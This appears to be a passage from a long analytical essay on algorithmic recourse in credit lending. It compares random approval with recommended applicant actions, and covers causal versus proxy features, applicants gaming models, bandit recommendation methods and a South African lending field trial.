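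The accuracy figures show the same pattern. Adding the lottery to recourse raised the true AUC in six of these seven populations and made almost no difference in the seventh, causal blind. The combination was still less accurate than the lottery alone in the gaming population (0.732 against 0.763), in both mixed populations and in causal linked. This may be because people who have gamed the model still supply much of the training data. A lender could try leaving their records out when it retrains, or giving the model data on who acted on a recommendation, but Chien and colleagues didn't test either.

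Adding random approval to recourse seems to cost the lender little. In the causal population, the combination produced the same multiples of repayers and defaulters as recourse alone, 1.6 and 1.3. In the gaming population, both multiples rose from 1.3 to 1.4. Recourse leaves far fewer people in the queue, so a lottery at any given rate reverses fewer rejections. The combination also made little difference to applicants, with 1.17 reapplications instead of 1.21 in the causal population and 1.53 instead of 1.68 in the gaming one.

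The German population is again the exception. There the combination approved only 15.7% of the group, less than either lottery alone. Guaranteed recourse with the inverse-probability lottery did best, at 37.2%.

A combined policy could also have a problem that the simulation assumes away. Someone who knows that one in ten rejected applicants gets a loan anyway may reapply without doing anything first. If the rate were one in a hundred, few people would bother to wait, but the lender would also learn much less from the random approvals.

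## How causal links and missing measurements change the real benefit

In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, net improvement is better evidence for using causal features than approval rates are. When every feature that applicants could change was a cause of repayment, each action raised their chance of repaying by 18 to 23 percentage points on average. The gain was 11 or 12 points when one of the two changeable features was a cause, and 3 points when neither was. The German population was an exception, since the model included every cause but the advice lowered the chance of repaying by 32 points.

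### How the simulation computes it

After a rejection, the simulation applies the recommended change to the applicant's features. It keeps the causes of the changed features as they were, draws new values for everything those features affect, and generates a new outcome. Net improvement is the average change in outcome over all returning applicants.

The paper defines the measure twice, and the definitions disagree. In words, it is the average change in the likelihood of the *true* outcome. The formula printed beside those words is

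Σᵢ [p̂(xᵢ + aᵢ) − p̂(xᵢ)] ÷ n,

where n is the number of returning applicants and p̂, with the hat, is the paper's symbol for the *predicted* probability. The difference matters because every recommended action raises the current model's prediction, whether or not it affects repayment. If the simulation had used the formula as printed, gaming would have counted as improvement.

The results fit the paper's wording better than its formula. In the gaming population, the retrained model approved about half of the returning applicants, so its predictions for them must have risen from below one half to above it. An average rise of 3 points would be far too small for that. The German figure also could not be negative if it had been calculated with the model that recommended the actions. The formula is therefore probably a mistake, and the figures below are best read as changes in the true chance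 of repaying.

### What the model sees and what it leaves out

The table sorts the populations by which causes the model includes. An asterisk again marks a feature that the lender wrongly treats as a cause. The last column gives the share of returning applicants whose recourse was invalid.

| Population | Changeable causes in the model | Changeable non-causes in the model | Causes missing | Net improvement (points) | Invalid recourse |
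|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal blind | x₁, x₂ | None | None | 23.1 | 19.5% |
| Causal | x₁, x₂ | None | None | 21.7 | 20.3% |
| Causal equal | x₁, x₂ | None | None | 21.4 | 19.7% |
| Causal linked | x₁, x₂, which are linked | None | None | 17.9 | 24.1% |
| Mixed proxy | x₁ | x₂*, in place of x₂ | x₂ | 12.4 | 36.0% |
| Mixed downstream | x₁ | x₂* | None | 10.6 | 33.0% |
| Gaming | None | x₁*, x₂* | x₁ | 3.2 | 48.7% |
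| German | Income, savings, loan size, loan length | Education | None | −32.0 | 69.4% |

The causal and mixed proxy populations give the cleanest comparison because repayment follows the same equation in both. In the mixed proxy population, the lender has no measurement of x₂ and uses a stand-in, which lowers net improvement per action by 9.3 points. The lender can't advise people to change something it doesn't record, so some of their effort goes into gaming the stand-in. If the applicant who needs 1.5 more points to be approved splits the change evenly between a cause and a stand-in, their chance of repaying rises from 18% to 32%. It would rise to 50% if they put all of the change into causes.

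Net improvement can also fall when the model isn't missing a cause. In the mixed downstream population, the model includes everything that affects repayment, but net improvement is still slightly lower than in the mixed proxy population. The model there also includes a feature that people can change without affecting repayment, which reduces the benefit. In both mixed populations, half of the changeable features are causes, and net improvement is roughly half that of the causal population.

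In the mixed downstream case, the lender could drop x₂* and still have every cause in its model. In the mixed proxy case, dropping the proxy would leave the lender knowing nothing about x₂, so it would be better to measure x₂ itself. For example, a lender that uses retirement accounts because it has no record of income could start asking for payslips. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that some causes are hard to measure and that lenders may not be able to avoid proxies.

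The 3.2-point gain in the gaming population should be zero if neither changeable feature affects repayment. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because all five policies that involve recourse gave a positive figure there, between 3.1 and 5.0. The features may affect repayment indirectly, since the paper calls a feature non-causal if it doesn't *directly* cause repayment. Or the gain may be a by-product of how the simulation draws new values. With either explanation, a difference of two or three points between populations probably shouldn't be given much weight.

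Net improvement also counts some effort as a benefit even though a correct model would never have required it. Take a member of the excluded group in the causal population with x₁ + x₂ = 0. The marker adds 1 to their true log-odds, bringing them to 0.5, which is a 62% chance of repaying. Suppose the damaged data have led the model to subtract 2 for the marker. The person must then raise x₁ + x₂ by 2.5 to be approved, which raises their true chance of repaying to 95%. The simulation records this as an improvement of 33 percentage points, although the person should have had the loan at the start.

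### Recommendations that stop working

An action has an 80% chance of being honoured in the causal population, 64% in the mixed proxy population and 51% in the gaming population. If those chances stayed the same at every attempt, people would need about 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95 attempts per approval. The reported numbers of reapplications are slightly lower, at 1.21, 1.40 and 1.68, because they leave out people still waiting at the end.

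Retraining explains the higher failure rates in the populations with non-causal features. One action in five failed even when every feature was a cause, and the reason for that is less obvious. König and colleagues prove that acting on causes is safe under certain conditions, but their theorem is about the best possible model. The simulated lender refits a logistic regression to a modest number of loans, so its estimates change from one period to the next. If a recommendation takes someone just over the approval line, a small shift in those estimates can put them back below it. König and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retraining on the *same* data was enough to invalidate recourse.

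The simulation probably understates the problem for real borrowers, because its applicants finish every action within one period and the equations for repayment never change. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a recommended action such as getting a degree can take years, and its effect may have changed by then. They find that even causal recourse designed to be robust can fail over time unless the world is stationary, which they consider unlikely.

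A recourse guarantee moves this risk from the applicant to the lender. Under a guarantee, "invalid" actions are those that the current model would reject but the lender has promised to honour. They made up 18.5% of the total in the causal population, 47.0% in mixed proxy and 68.5% in gaming. A lender in the gaming population would overrule its own model for about two out of three returning applicants. The share is higher than without the guarantee, perhaps because each honoured promise adds training data for the next model showing that the changed features no longer predict repayment.

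Net improvement per action was also higher with the guarantee in every population except the German one. In the causal population, for example, it was 26.0 points with the guarantee and 21.7 without it. Everyone with the guarantee acts once, from their starting point, while the average without it includes people who narrowly missed approval and reapplied after a small second change.

### Why linked features did worse

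Repayment depends on x₁ and x₂ with the same weights in the causal and causal linked populations, but net improvement was about 4 points lower in the causal linked one. This seems odd because a link can let people qualify with a smaller change.

The simulated lender couldn't use the causal link because its recourse software ignores the effects of one feature on another. This explains why there was no saving, but not the loss, which Chien and colleagues don't discuss.

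The published totals suggest that many rejected applicants had no available action. Under a guarantee, everyone who acts gets a loan in the next period, so only newcomers rejected in the last period should still be waiting at the end. In the causal population there were 67 of them, which fits a model that approves about a third of 100 newcomers. In the linked population there were only 40. The model would have to approve 60 of 100 newcomers to leave so few, but even the lender that started from a fair sample approved 39. About 20 people per period, roughly a third of those rejected, therefore seem to be missing from the linked population. Most likely, the software found no feasible change for them and they dropped out of the count, though this is an inference.

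If this is right, net improvement would be lower because the people who dropped out would have been those furthest below the approval line, who had the most to gain. Someone who goes from a 40% chance to 50% gains 10 points, while someone who starts at 10% would have gained 40. Features that rise and fall together also spread people's scores more widely, which puts more applicants out of reach. This fits the fair-start lender's true AUC, which is 0.836 in the linked population and 0.777 in the causal one. If raising one feature lowered the other, that could also have reduced the gain, but it would normally have narrowed the spread of scores.

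A separate test by Chien and colleagues shows that a limit on one feature can keep recourse from correcting the model, even when every feature is causal. They ran the causal population twice with different ceilings on x₁. With a ceiling of 1.5, members of the excluded group could raise x₁ enough to make up for the model's mistake about them, and their repayments then corrected the model. With a ceiling of 1, they couldn't, and the model's negative weight on the group lasted the whole run. The lender in the second run would have appeared to offer a remedy that nobody in the group could use.

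Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, a lender generally can't be certain the action will work unless it knows the true equations connecting them. Knowing which feature affects which is not enough, and neither is any amount of data. Their proof uses two sets of equations for three features that produce identical data, even in randomised experiments. But for a person whose features are 1, 0 and 0, the two sets give different results for what would have happened if the first feature had been 0. Under one set the third feature stays at 0, and under the other it becomes K, which can be any whole number. A lender can still promise to approve whoever carries out the action, but it can't promise that the action will have the predicted effect on that person.

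This result is about certainty, but a lender can accept less than that. For example, it can recommend changes that would take an applicant well past the approval line, so that a moderate error about the knock-on effects doesn't matter. The applicant then has to make more effort, which offsets some of the effort the causal link was supposed to save.

### Advice that made repayment less likely

The German population is simulated, despite its name. Chien and colleagues give its log-odds of repayment as 0.3 × (income + savings − loan size − loan length). The letters they use and the 0.3 match a loan market that Karimi and colleagues invented for their own experiments, so Chien and colleagues very probably adapted the population from that market.

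Karimi and colleagues chose relationships that seemed intuitive to them. In their version, income rises with age, and savings rise with income once income passes a threshold. Larger loans run longer because people can afford only so much per month. Gender affects education, income, loan size and loan length. Age, gender and education affect repayment only through other features.

Applicants who followed this lender's advice became, on average, 32 percentage points less likely to repay, although by the usual test the lender should have done well, since its model included all four direct causes and applicants could change them. A fall that large is possible only if rejected applicants had, on average, at least a 32% chance of repaying beforehand, so the model was already turning away many people who would have repaid.

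One possible reason is that Chien and colleagues deleted every repayer of one gender from the starting data. If they kept the coding of Karimi and colleagues, this was the gender with higher incomes. The first model was then trained on many high earners who had all defaulted. A weight on gender could account for most of this pattern, but the fitting method discourages large weights, so the model may have partly attributed the defaults to higher income and savings. If those weights were reversed, recourse would direct people to change their income and savings in the wrong direction. The true AUC under recourse was only 0.563, barely better than random scoring, which is consistent with badly wrong weights.

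The other candidate is a term that Chien and colleagues don't print. In the original market, the log-odds are

0.3 × (−L − D + I + S + I × S),

where L is loan size, D is loan length, I is income and S is savings, each on a scale where zero is roughly average. The product I × S has a strange consequence. Consider someone with an income of −2 and savings of −3 who takes an average loan. Their log-odds are 0.3 × (−2 − 3 + 6) = 0.3, a 57% chance of repaying. If they raise their savings to the average, the log-odds become 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, and the chance falls to 35%. In this market, more savings hurt anyone whose income is below −1. A logistic regression without the product term could still learn that savings help on the whole, and recommend more of them to everyone. If the simulation kept this term, some of the harm comes from an equation that few people would defend as a description of real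 borrowers.

The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The comparison with random approval is even less reliable. The uniform lottery approved 27.1% of the group's applications and recourse only 8.4%, but the lottery runs also have the implausible true AUC of 0.986. Their loan totals look wrong too. The lottery supposedly approved 7.0 times as many repayers and 6.7 times as many defaulters as the lender approved with no intervention. With no intervention, the lender approved about 17% of applicants, so approving everyone would have produced only about six times as many loans.

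Those errors don't explain the poor recourse results, which come from different runs. Net improvement was negative under all five policies that used recourse, from −31.1 to −45.0 points. The exact size is doubtful, because an invalid recourse rate of 69% should have left at least 180 people waiting at the end, but the paper reports 74. Even so, the case shows that recourse can do harm even when a model's features are causes. Recourse follows the model's weights, so if a weight has the wrong sign, people are advised to change a real cause in the wrong direction. A lender could guard against the most obvious mistakes by never advising applicants to borrow more or earn less, but that wouldn't catch the savings problem, where the advice sounds sensible.

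### How much effort the improvement is worth

The figures that Chien and colleagues report allow a rough calculation of how much effort recourse can justify. Suppose a lender earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, and a rejected applicant has a chance p of repaying. Approving that person by lottery is worth

pG − (1 − p)L.

If the person first carries out an action that raises the chance by Δ, the same loan is worth Δ × (L + G) more, because each extra repayment both avoids a loss and earns a profit. Against this stands the effort. Let e be the cost of one action and h the chance that the lender honours it, so that each approval takes 1/h actions on average. Recourse is then cheaper than random approval, per loan, if

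e ÷ h < Δ × (L + G).

With a loss of 1,000 and a profit of 200, Δ is multiplied by 1,200. In the causal population, an action can cost at most 0.797 × 0.217 × 1,200, or about 208, and still be worthwhile. The last column shows the same calculation under a recourse guarantee, where h is 1 and net improvement takes its higher value.

| Population | Chance the action is honoured | Largest worthwhile effort | Largest worthwhile effort with a guarantee |
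|---|---|---|---|
| Causal blind | 80.5% | 223 | 336 |
| Causal | 79.7% | 208 | 312 |
| Causal equal | 80.3% | 206 | 313 |
| Causal linked | 75.9% | 163 | 272 |
| Mixed proxy | 64.0% | 95 | 214 |
| Mixed downstream | 67.0% | 85 | 182 |
| Gaming | 51.3% | 20 | 60 |
| German | 30.6% | None | None |

For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, the limits without a guarantee come to about ten hours of effort in the causal population, under five in mixed proxy and one in gaming. Ten hours might be enough to sort out old debts and set up a repayment plan, but not to earn a degree or save carefully for a year. So on a loan of this size, recourse may fail the test even when every feature is a cause. The limit grows in proportion to the stakes, and if a default costs 50,000, the same percentages justify a great deal of work.

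The limit is about ten times higher in the causal population than in the gaming one, mostly because net improvement is nearly seven times as large. The rest of the difference comes from the better chance that the lender honours the action. In the mixed proxy case, the 9.3 points lost because the lender doesn't record x₂ are worth about 112 per approval, so verifying x₂ would be worthwhile if it cost less than that for each loan.

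The applicant makes the effort, but the lender receives the gain of 1,200 times Δ. A lender that considers only its own finances would therefore prefer recourse whenever Δ is above zero, even in the gaming population, where applicants might put in hundreds of dollars' worth of effort for a gain of $38.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule undervalues recourse by treating an action as wasted if the lender doesn't honour it, since someone who has paid off debt and been rejected again still has less debt. If every action keeps its full effect, h drops out of the formula and the limits rise to 260 in the causal population, 149 in mixed proxy and 38 in gaming. The limits would also rise if the rule counted the benefits of improvement outside this one loan and the harm that defaulting does to borrowers. Counting the time applicants spend waiting would raise them too, because lottery applicants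 reapply about three times as often as recourse applicants in the causal population.

The comparison also assumes that the same person gets the loan either way, but only a lottery can give loans to people who have no feasible action. An average hides how much effort varies between applicants, since the required change may be easy for one and impossible for another.

The largest omission is probably the value of what the lender learns about the excluded group, which is usually greater when people haven't changed anything. If v is the extra value of a lottery outcome, the condition becomes

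e ÷ h < Δ × (L + G) − v.

With v at 100, the largest worthwhile effort falls from 208 to 128 in the causal population and from 95 to 31 in the mixed proxy population. In the gaming population, no effort is worthwhile. Nobody has estimated v for a real lender. It should be high for the first few dozen outcomes from a group the model has never approved, and close to zero once the model predicts that group accurately, so a lender might reasonably start with random approvals and switch to recourse later.

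## Experiments in which the causes must be estimated

Chien and colleagues knew exactly what caused repayment in their simulation. A real lender has to estimate which features affect which others, how strongly, and how much of an applicant's situation will stay the same when they reapply. Researchers have tested methods for estimating most of this, but the best-known experiments start from a causal graph that the researchers drew themselves.

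### A known graph with unknown equations

Karimi and colleagues proved that a lender who doesn't know the true equations can't be certain an action will work. They then developed two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. Both need the causal graph and assume that no hidden variable affects two of the features.

One method averages over many possible equations. Suppose savings depend on income. The lender fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible curves, to past data. The method assumes that everything else affecting savings adds an error term with a bell-shaped distribution. It estimates this term for the applicant from their current income and savings, holds it fixed, and predicts a range of possible savings after a raise.

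The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates how the action would turn out, on average, for people who match the applicant on every feature the action can't affect. This ignores what could be learned about the applicant from their own savings, so to be safe the method usually has to recommend actions that require more effort.

With either method, the lender looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

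E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[h],

where h is the model's score after the action, and the average and standard deviation cover the possible results. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the expected score has to reach 0.7. A larger γ makes approval more likely but costs the applicant more effort.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on their invented loan market with seven features. The table shows results for a logistic regression with γ set to 2.5. Effort is the size of the change as a percentage of each feature's range.

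| How the lender predicts an action's effects | Actions that led to approval | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| A single linear fit | 19% | 15.4 |
| A single flexible fit | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many curves | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The single fits include no safety margin, so a small error about savings can leave someone just short of approval. The 19% success rate is an extreme case, since the same linear fit succeeded 94% of the time when the lender's model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Averaging over curves worked every time here and required 14% more effort than the true equations did. It still succeeded 95% of the time on a smaller artificial dataset that violated its assumption about error terms.

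These figures show roughly how much of recourse's advantage remains. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, an action in the causal population was worth about 260 per loan if the lender always honoured it. If only 19% of actions led to approval, that would fall to about 49. With averaging over curves, every action would succeed but take 14% more effort, so the ideal action could cost at most about 228. This combines two different simulations, and Karimi and colleagues measured approval by a fixed model rather than repayment. Still, it suggests that not knowing the equations need not reduce that advantage much if the lender allows for its uncertainty.

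A mistake in the graph is harder to guard against. If the lender wrongly draws an arrow from retirement accounts to repayment, it will advise applicants to open accounts, which won't make them safer borrowers. Averaging over equations doesn't help, because they all contain the same wrong arrow. Karimi and colleagues suggest that a lender who knows only part of the graph should recommend only actions whose effects it can still work out.

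### The same person before and after

Even the correct equations leave something open, because people's circumstances can change between applications. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* illustrates this with students resitting an exam. A student's score is

office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where office hours count as 1 for students who attended and 0 for those who didn't. The other three vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1. By the resit, the student has the same ability but new levels of stress and sleep.

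If a student who skipped office hours and scored −3 attends them and tries again, their chance of passing depends on how much carries over from the first attempt.

| What carries over | Chance of passing the resit |
|---|---|
| Ability, stress and sleep | 0% |
| Ability only | 14% |
| Nothing | 50% |

Karimi and colleagues' average over curves relies on the assumption in the top row, and their average over similar people relies on the one in the bottom row. The lender can't tell which row is right from records of people who applied only once, however many it has. It needs observations of the same people before and after they act.

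*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proposes a method based on percentiles. For each feature that the action affects, the lender finds the applicant's percentile among people with the same values for that feature's causes. It then draws a new percentile, linked to the old one by a number τ, and converts it into a feature value using the new values of the causes. The percentile stays the same if τ = 1, and the new one doesn't depend on the old one at all if τ = 0. Repeating this many times gives the probability that the model will approve the applicant. Without before-and-after data, the lender can only try several values of τ and see how much this probability changes.

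The method relies on *post-recourse stability*, which means that an action doesn't alter the hidden influences on features it leaves alone. For features it does affect, the lasting influences stay the same and the temporary ones vary as they did before. The condition fails if practice makes people better at a repeated test or if resits are stressful. In one version of the exam example, average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1 before the resit. If all students attended office hours, 50% would pass under the original conditions but only 21% under the new ones, a drop that couldn't be predicted from first-exam data.

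If stability fails, the lender can learn directly from people who reapplied, predicting each new feature value from its new causes and the person's old values. In a linear model with plenty of data, using the old values reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the hidden influences on the two occasions. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the variance roughly in half.

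The researchers used records of 10,459 applicants for a home equity line of credit. They chose ten features and assumed a causal graph that puts these in five ordered groups, with each group affecting all later ones. They then predicted what would happen if rejected applicants who had paid late on many of their accounts and used over half of their available credit improved on both. Lower values of τ gave a wider spread of predicted scores. This follows from how the method works, and the data include nobody who made these changes.

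For the other tests, the researchers simulated people's second applications. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 reapplicants, a statistical test of the percentile model gave false alarms at about the intended rate when the model was right, and usually detected the problem when everyone's percentile rose after recourse. In the second case, learning directly from reapplicants predicted the results best, and the percentile model did worst. But the direct method had a lot of data, because the researchers started with 10,000 records and assumed that every rejected person reapplied.

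A lender can collect this kind of data without making extra loans, because reapplicants disclose their new features whether or not it approves them. The data are useful for an excluded group, but they only help predict whether the model will approve people, and the lender still has to lend to them to learn whether they repay. The method also requires that people's decisions to act depend only on recorded features, and that every kind of rejected applicant has some chance of acting. Someone who acts because a relative has promised to help with the payments would violate the first requirement if the lender didn't know about the promise.

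### Retraining on a graph drawn in advance

Avasarala and colleagues also assume that the lender knows the graph, but they let the model change as people respond to it. Their loan data use the same seven features as Karimi and colleagues' market. In the equations behind the data, an extra unit of education raises income by 0.5, and an extra unit of income raises savings by 1.5, so an extra unit of education raises savings by 0.75.

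The recommended action comes from comparing an extra unit of effort's effect on the score with its cost. Suppose the model gives income and savings a weight of 1 each and education a weight of 0. Using the paper's relative costs, the calculation is:

| Feature | Total effect on the score | Relative cost | Effort with the graph | Effort without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 | 3 | 0.42 | 0 |
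| Income | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show the effect divided by the cost, omitting a common factor. A lender that ignored the graph would tell applicants to focus on savings, while one that used it would tell them to focus on income.

The lender then refits the model to data that include the predicted responses and repeats this until the weights stop changing. Avasarala and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts the weights slightly each time instead of refitting them fully.

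Full refitting settled quickly on the loan data when actions were hard to take, but not when κ, which measures how easy actions are, was 5, 10 or 15. The gentler version kept making progress. On the Taiwan credit data, full refitting settled at every value tested. The theorem guarantees this only for κ below about 10⁻⁸. Effort is proportional to κ, so the guarantee covers only cases in which people barely respond to the advice. Avasarala and colleagues attribute the strict limit to a worst-case estimate.

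The instability may come partly from the paper's choice of a model without a constant term. Every applicant gets the same advice, so everyone's features shift by the same amount, and so do their outcomes. A constant term could absorb these shifts, and refitting would then leave the other weights unchanged. In practice, only some people would act, so the shifts would be uneven and retraining could still change the weights even with a constant term.

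The retrained models predicted outcomes better than a model that ignored people's responses, especially when actions were easy to take. But Avasarala and colleagues don't compare these models with recourse that ignores the causal graph, so their results don't show how much the graph contributed.

The Taiwan data cover 30,000 credit card clients. Avasarala and colleagues combine 23 variables into six features, draw a graph for them, and estimate the strength of each arrow by regression. The dataset records who defaulted, but the method needs a continuous outcome, so they fit a logistic regression to the defaults and use its predicted probabilities instead. This makes the outcome an exact function of the six features, with no hidden causes, so the experiment can't show whether the graph is wrong.

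Both outcomes also seem to be reversed. The framework treats higher scores as better, but the Taiwan score, as described, is the predicted chance of *default*. The printed formula for the loan data is the one from Karimi and colleagues' market with a minus sign in front, so larger loans raise the score. These may just be errors in the write-up. If they aren't, the advice in both experiments moved people in the wrong direction. The theorem holds either way, because it doesn't depend on the signs of the effects.

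### Finding causes from how people respond

Retraining may also reveal which features are causes. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen when people try to raise their scores. If a model rewards a feature that isn't a cause, people change it but their outcomes stay the same, so the feature stops predicting well, whereas changing a causal feature also improves their outcomes.

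Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have always been equal in a lender's data, and the true outcome equals x₁. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the lender might give each feature a weight of one half. If x₂ is easier to change, applicants raise it by, say, 1. The new records have x₂ = x₁ + 1, but the outcome still equals x₁. Now the only weights that fit both the old and new records are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The next applicants therefore raise x₁, which improves their outcomes.

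In the general model, each person can make a limited effort and puts it into the feature that raises their predicted outcome most per unit of effort. After each batch of people, the lender refits a linear regression to all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the lender's estimates for the features people have changed approach the true effects as more people change them. To learn the effect of every feature, the lender also needs a rule for choosing between models that fit equally well, one that eventually leads people to change each feature.

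This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' argument that designing for improvement requires causal knowledge, because people's responses serve as an experiment that provides it. The lender could instead reward one feature at a time until it knew the effect of each, but Bechavod and colleagues doubt that a bank would ignore most of an applicant's data just to learn these effects. Under their approach, the people who invested in x₂ contribute to the experiment through effort that doesn't improve their outcomes.

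The proof requires that people make real changes. If applicants borrow money to inflate their savings for a week, saving will look useless to the lender even if real saving helps. The model also assumes that changing one feature doesn't affect the others. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) studies a more general case, in which an action can change several features and the decision-maker can't see all of them. For example, if people raise their savings by cutting spending that the lender doesn't record, the lender may mistake savings for the cause. That mistake would do little harm as long as future applicants raised their savings the same way.

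Bechavod and colleagues also assume that the lender sees everyone's outcome, which is not true under selective labels. If the lender keeps rejecting an excluded group after its members respond, it learns nothing from their efforts. It might still learn from other people which features are causes, but not how likely the group is to repay.

### Learning which advice works

A lender might not need to learn the causes at all if it can find out which recommendations work. Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, treat this as a *bandit* problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options and learns only about the ones it picks. Their main algorithm, LinUCB, uses a fixed set of target profiles, which are feature combinations from past records that the lender's model would approve. For each rejected applicant, it works as follows:

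1. List the profiles that the applicant could reach, given the features they can't change.
2. For each profile, calculate the chance E that the applicant will make the change. This is exp(−ν × effort), where a larger ν means that effort puts people off more.
3. Give each profile the score E × (θ̂ + b ÷ √V). Here θ̂ is the estimated chance that someone with that profile will repay, V measures how much data the lender has about it, and b controls how strongly the algorithm favours profiles it knows little about.
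4. Recommend the profile with the highest score.
5. When the result comes in, record a 1 if the person made the change and repaid, and a 0 otherwise. If a result hasn't arrived after m rounds, count it as a 0.
6. Update the estimate for that profile.

Each profile has its own estimate, θ̂, so the update is simple. V is λ plus the sum of E² over past recommendations of that profile. θ̂ is the sum of E × R over the same recommendations, divided by V, where R is the recorded result. The constant λ keeps a few early successes from having too much influence.

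Suppose θ̂ is 0.6 for profile A and 0.5 for profile B, and V is 100 for A and 4 for B. With b = 1, the terms in brackets are 0.7 and 1.0. If both changes are equally easy, the algorithm recommends B, although A has the higher estimate, because there is so little data on B. If the applicant has an 80% chance of completing the change to A and a 50% chance of completing the change to B, the scores become 0.56 and 0.50, and the algorithm recommends A.

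LinUCB requires the probability that each person will make a change. Kanamori and colleagues also tested an alternative that uses randomised decision trees to learn this probability from past results. The alternative is more flexible but has no theoretical guarantee.

The researchers ran both algorithms on the Taiwan credit data, a small diabetes dataset and criminal-justice records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They averaged the results over ten runs, each with 1,000 rejected people. On all three datasets, both algorithms made better recommendations over time and led to more good outcomes than two existing recourse methods. LinUCB required about as much effort from people as the existing methods did. The tree-based algorithm did better than LinUCB when LinUCB had only noisy information about how likely people were to act.

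However, nobody in these datasets followed a recommendation. Kanamori and colleagues decided whether an action had worked by taking the outcome of the person whose profile the action copied and adding some noise. This assumes that people who reach a profile become like those who already had it, as in Fokkema and colleagues' compliant case, so the experiment couldn't detect gaming. With real outcomes the algorithm could detect some gaming, but it keeps only one estimate per profile. Someone who only had to open a retirement account might end up with the same profile as someone who also had to raise their income, and the algorithm would treat their results as equally informative.

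The simulated feedback also arrived quickly, after about five rounds on average, with one rejected applicant per round. A lender that rejects 100 people in two years would wait at least 100 rounds for the outcome of a two-year loan. With the experiment's cut-off of ten rounds, it would record every repayment as a failure. It could use a longer cut-off, but this would weaken the theoretical guarantee, which limits how far the average reward can fall short of the best possible. The average reward lies between 0 and 1, and with the experiment's settings the permitted shortfall after 1,000 rounds is still greater than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge long delays as a major limitation.

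For an excluded group, it matters more that the experiments included only people who had been rejected and also had a bad outcome in the data. This left no mistaken rejections to correct, so the results don't show how well the method would help people who would have repaid anyway.

LinUCB explores, which makes the choice between recourse and random approval less clear-cut. It sometimes recommends an action mainly because the lender doesn't know how well the action works. A lottery tests lending to people as they are, while LinUCB tests changes that applicants have to make, so they supply the effort as well as sharing the risk of default. Someone might spend a year on a course partly so that the lender can find out whether the course helps. A lender that did this without telling applicants could be criticized for much the same reasons as one that ran a secret lottery.

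Unlike a policy that combines recourse with random approval, LinUCB never approves anyone who hasn't changed, so the lender can't learn that a group would have repaid without changing. LinUCB may also have nothing to recommend to that group. People with a marker they can't change can only reach profiles that include it, so if the lender's records contain nobody with the marker whom the model would approve, the list in step 1 is empty. The lender would then have to invent profiles that match nobody in its records, or lend to some members of the group as they are.

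## What field trials show about random approval and changed behaviour

Each trial below tests only one of the two remedies, or something close to it, so comparing the remedies means comparing different people in different countries. A direct test would divide one lender's rejected applicants in half at random, give recourse to one half, approve some of the other half by chance, and compare the costs. The trials do show how real applicants and lenders behave, which the simulations had to assume.

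### A second look for rejected applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a trial at a South African company that made small, expensive loans to low-income workers. The company rejected half of its new applicants, and its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. In autumn 2004, eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants. Loan officers approved 1,405 in the usual way and sorted the rest into 787 marginal rejections and 705 "egregious" ones, rejected for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts.

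A computer then picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random for the loan officer to approve. The other 462 stayed rejected. The chance of selection was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores. The company told none of the applicants about the randomisation.

Branch staff still made the final decisions, and their pay depended partly on how loans performed. They approved only 53% of the selected applicants, which produced 172 loans. Those loans equal 11.5% of the 1,492 rejections, close to the 10% lottery Chien and colleagues seem to have simulated and far above the 1% they describe.

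The typical loan was $127, or 40% of the borrower's monthly income, for four months. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470, an annual rate of about 200%. Of the marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved in the usual way. Karlan and Zinman estimate that random approval was profitable, earning the company about $32 on each marginal loan after staff costs, or roughly $5,500 in total. They stress that the figure is rough, and ordinary loans earned much more.

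The lender profited from random approvals largely because of the interest rate it charged. If defaulters had repaid nothing, it would have gained 470 rand on each repaid loan of 1,000 and lost 1,000 on each default. It would then have broken even at a repayment rate of 68%. A lender that earns only 200 rand on each repaid loan breaks even at 83%, and would have lost about 142 rand per loan on the same borrowers. A bank that charges ordinary interest therefore shouldn't expect random approvals to be profitable.

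### What the loans did for borrowers

Six to twelve months later, surveyors reached 626 of the 787 households. The researchers also obtained credit reports for nearly everyone. The table compares all selected applicants with all unselected ones. About half of the selected applicants got a loan, so the effects on borrowers are roughly twice as large as the differences in the table.

| Outcome | Effect of being selected |
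|---|---|
| Applicant is working | +11 percentage points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 points |
| Household income is above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Applicant has a credit score after one year | +7.6 points |
| Mental health index | −0.15 standard deviations |
| Average of all survey outcomes | +0.07 standard deviations |

The effects on poverty and mental health are less certain than the others. All the applicants were employed when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped some of them keep their jobs, perhaps by covering transport costs or a family emergency. The worse mental health came mainly from stress.

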